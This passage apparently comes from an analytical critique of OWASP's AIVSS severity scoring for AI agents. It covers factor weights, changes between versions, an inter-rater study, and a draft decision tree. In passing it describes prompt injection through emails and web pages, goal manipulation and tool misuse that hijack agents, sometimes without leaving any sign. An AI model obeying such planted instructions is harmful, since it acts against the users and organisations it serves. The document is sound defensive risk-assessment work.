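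### Do all ten factors matter equally?

The formula gives each factor the same weight. Comparing two agents shows the effect. One pays a company's bills without approval. The other is a research assistant that can only read and needs a person's approval for every action. It also remembers past sessions, works with many other agents, varies a lot in its answers and keeps poor logs.

| Factor | Payment agent | Research assistant |
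|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 1 | 0 |
| Natural language | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 1 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 |

If both agents use a software library with a flaw whose published CVSS score is 6.0, each gets an AIVSS score of 7.9. But an attacker who hijacks the payment agent can steal money, while one who hijacks the research assistant can't do anything without a person's approval.

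OWASP could reply that CVSS should capture the difference. It tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate harm to other systems, so the payment agent's flaw should start with a higher CVSS score. This works if the assessor rescores the flaw for each agent instead of using the published score, but the agent's tools then raise the result twice, through the CVSS score and through the tools factor. If the assessor doesn't rescore the flaw, the equal weights hide the most important difference between the agents.

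OWASP already has some of the information it would need to weight the factors unequally. Version 0.8 includes a matrix of the factors that most heavily influence each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use it. For tool misuse, the matrix lists autonomy, tools and natural language.

The tie between the two agents also depends on the value of a partial score. The payment agent has three full scores and four partial ones, and the research assistant has four full and two partial. The research assistant would have the higher sum if a partial score counted 0.3 (4.6 against 4.2), and the payment agent would if it counted 0.8 (6.2 against 5.6). Both values keep "partial" between "none" and "full", so the factor sum fails the renumbering test.

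Some factors don't clearly correspond to danger. An agent that obeys every planted instruction in the same way is deterministic, so it gets 0 for non-determinism, while one that obeys half the time gets 0.5 or 1. OWASP argues that random behaviour calls for assessing the probability of an attack, but the formula uses only how much the agent's behaviour varies, not that probability.

### Judgement in OWASP's own examples

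The score depends on how the assessor reads the factor definitions, and OWASP's examples don't always follow them. In the goal manipulation example, self-modification gets a 1 because the assistant "updates its own goal state" during the attack. By the definition, a 1 requires an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write or run code. If the assessor gives self-modification a 0.5 instead, the severity score falls from 7.1 to 6.7, and the example that best illustrates the uplift drops from High to Medium.

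The CVSS score of 2.1 in that example is also doubtful. OWASP marks the attack as needing active user interaction because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the agent, but CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the CVSS score, so part of the jump from Low to High comes from starting with a score that was too low.

In the deepfake example, the factors seem to describe the attacker's agent. Autonomy gets a 1 because the deepfake operates by itself. Opacity gets a 1 because the deception is hard to detect, even though the definition of opacity concerns whether anyone can trace the agent's decisions. Opacity gets a 1 in all ten examples, so it doesn't distinguish them.

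It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. The scoring scale is based on whether the agent has each characteristic, which suggests one set of scores per agent. But OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability, and in several of its examples a factor gets a 0 because the characteristic isn't relevant to the attack. Two assessors who read the instructions differently could get very different factor sums for the same agent.

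### How version 0.5 scored the same examples

Version 0.5 used a different formula:

AIVSS = ((*C* + *F*)/2) × *T*.

The earlier version had no mitigation factor, and its threat multiplier applied to the whole score. OWASP suggested 1.0 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 for one with a working exploit and 0.91 for one with no known exploit. Version 0.8 lowers the last value to 0.50 but applies the multiplier only to the uplift. This change matters most for flaws with low CVSS scores. Without a known exploit, the version 0.8 score for goal manipulation would fall from 7.1 to 4.7, while the score for tool misuse would fall only from 9.9 to 9.7.

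OWASP changed both the formula and the factor scores, and replaced a factor for goal-driven planning with the one for natural language. The table shows the effects of the new formula and the new scores separately.

| Example | 0.5 formula, 0.5 factor sum | 0.5 formula, 0.8 factor sum | 0.8 formula, 0.5 factor sum | 0.8 formula, 0.8 factor sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse (CVSS 9.4) | 8.7 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
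| Goal manipulation (CVSS 2.1) | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The score for goal manipulation rose by 4.1 points between the versions. The new formula alone accounts for 2.2 of those points, and the higher factor sum accounts for the other 1.9.

All ten examples moved up by at least one severity band. Version 0.5 rated four of them High, five Medium and one Low. The attacks are mostly the same in both versions, so a company that had set its priorities with version 0.5 would have seen its risks appear to grow sharply when it switched versions.

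The compromised library example shows why OWASP might have wanted a new formula. The library gives an attacker complete control of the machine as soon as the agent starts, and its CVSS score is 9.3. OWASP originally gave it a factor sum of only 1.0, because it considered the flaw a conventional software flaw that the agent did little to amplify. Averaging the two numbers produced a score of 5.0, or Medium, even though an attacker with complete control of the machine can do just as much harm when the agent is simple. In version 0.8 the uplift can't be negative, so the final score can fall below the CVSS score only if the assessor credits a mitigation.

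The library attack also suggests that the scores may be unreliable. Version 0.5 gives it a factor sum of 1.0 in one passage, then a factor sum of 2.0 and a score of 5.5 in a later one. Version 0.8 gives essentially the same attack a factor sum of 6.5, although the wording of the factors changed much less than the sum did. If the designers' own results vary this much, those of outside assessors may vary at least as much.

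### Eight raters and a payments protocol

The best evidence on whether assessors agree comes from the August 2026 study of Google's protocol for agents that shop and pay. Aviv and colleagues scored threats to the protocol with AIVSS version 0.5, although version 0.8 had been out for five months. One person scored all 48 threats, and eight independent participants from universities and industry then scored a sample of 25.

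Each participant practised on two examples and then rated 15 threats, making 120 ratings in all. All participants rated five of the threats, and the other 20 were split into two batches, each rated by four people. For each threat, they answered the eleven CVSS questions and scored the ten factors. The researchers calculated the scores themselves, so arithmetic mistakes by participants couldn't cause disagreement.

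The participants' answers led to the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of the 120 ratings, or 92.5%. Two statistics correct for the agreement one would expect by chance:

| Statistic | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |

For both AC2 and alpha, 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had set a benchmark of 0.61 for AC2, and the result is well above it. The estimate for alpha is also above 0.61, but its interval extends below that value.

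Both statistics give partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring bands. If the calculation uses all five bands, from None to Critical, one rating of High and one of Medium get about 94% of full credit. AC2 is less sensitive than some other statistics to one band being much more common than the rest.

The spread of bands therefore matters, but Aviv and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 threats fell in each band. They chose threats from every band that occurred and included some close to the boundary of High. Since only eight of the 48 threats ever reach High, at least 17 of the 25 must be in a lower band. If at least 13 of those were Medium, someone who always answered "Medium" would have matched the original rater more than half the time.

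Raters can also agree on the band while disagreeing about the individual factors. In version 0.5, moving a factor from 0 to 1 changes the score by about half a point, so a threat that scores 5.0 would stay Medium even if another rater moved three factors from 0 to 1. The band is much less stable for a threat near a boundary. One of the eight High threats, in which an attacker plants text that the shopping agent reads before the user signs, scores 7.2. Lowering a single factor by 0.5 would bring the score to 6.9, which is Medium.

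The participants also had clearer instructions than OWASP provides. Aviv and colleagues counted non-determinism only when a model's decision helps the attack succeed, and self-modification only when the agent can alter its own code, prompts, settings or policies while running. These rules probably improved agreement, so assessors with only OWASP's definitions may agree less. OWASP would do well to adopt similar rules.

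Even perfect agreement among the eight raters would show only that people apply the method consistently. They all used the same formula and read the same descriptions, so if the factors have the wrong weights, all their scores will contain the same error. The study couldn't compare the scores with attacks on real payment systems because no complete public deployment of the protocol existed.

Version 0.8 could make it easier for raters to agree but make the scores less useful. For example, the threat of an attacker reusing a signed payment authorisation has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0 in the simplest deployment. Version 0.5 gives it 6.3, or Medium, while version 0.8's formula gives 9.3, or Critical, from the same numbers. If a formula rated every threat Critical, all raters would agree on the band, but the ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which threat to deal with first.

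### A decision tree for agents

OWASP is also working on a version of the SSVC decision tree for agents, to use alongside AIVSS. The draft appears in CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, where the introduction is still a placeholder. It has three questions with three answers each:

- **Exploitation:** there is no public way to exploit the flaw, there is a public proof of concept (PoC), or attackers are actively using it.
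- **Agentic impact level:** the agent is a "copilot" that needs human oversight and can't run code, a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic.
- **Systemic impact:** a compromise would be contained, would affect a major business function, or would threaten the whole organisation or public safety.

These answers combine into 27 paths. Eight lead to fixing the flaw immediately, eleven to fixing it ahead of schedule, and seven to fixing it on the normal schedule. Only one leads to "defer", and it requires the mildest answer to all three questions.

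That probably isn't possible for prompt injection. CERT/CC counts a flaw as having a public PoC if it has a "well-known method of exploitation", even if nobody has published code for it. Hiding instructions in an email or a web page is a well-known method, so every injection flaw would be rated at least "public PoC". An assessor could instead judge whether the method for the particular flaw is well known, and choose "none" for an unpublished attack with several unusual steps. The definition doesn't settle which reading is right.

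Under the broad reading, the answer to the first question is the same for an injection that works on every attempt and one that works once in a thousand, unless there is reliable evidence that attackers are using one of them. Such evidence is hard to get because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

The other two questions still distinguish between deployments. Suppose a leak of the salary lists counts as a significant impact and the exploitation value is public PoC. If version A of the office assistant is a copilot and version B is a specialist, the company should fix the flaw on its normal schedule in A and ahead of schedule in B. The tree then ranks the two versions correctly, and anyone who disagrees can look up the two paths and change them.

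This result holds only at the middle level of impact. If the impact is contained, both versions get the normal schedule, and if it is critical, both get a fix ahead of schedule. The result also depends on calling version A a copilot. Version A opens web pages without approval and can leak data that way, so an assessor might reasonably call it a specialist too. CERT/CC recommends working out the agent's level from supporting tables instead of choosing it directly, which may reduce disagreements.

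The draft leaves out two questions from the standard SSVC tree: how open the system is to attackers and whether an attacker can automate the attack. Both matter for agents. An assistant that reads mail from anyone and one that reads only its employee's typed requests could have the same tools and possible impact. The draft would recommend the same action for both, although a stranger can send instructions only to the one that reads mail.
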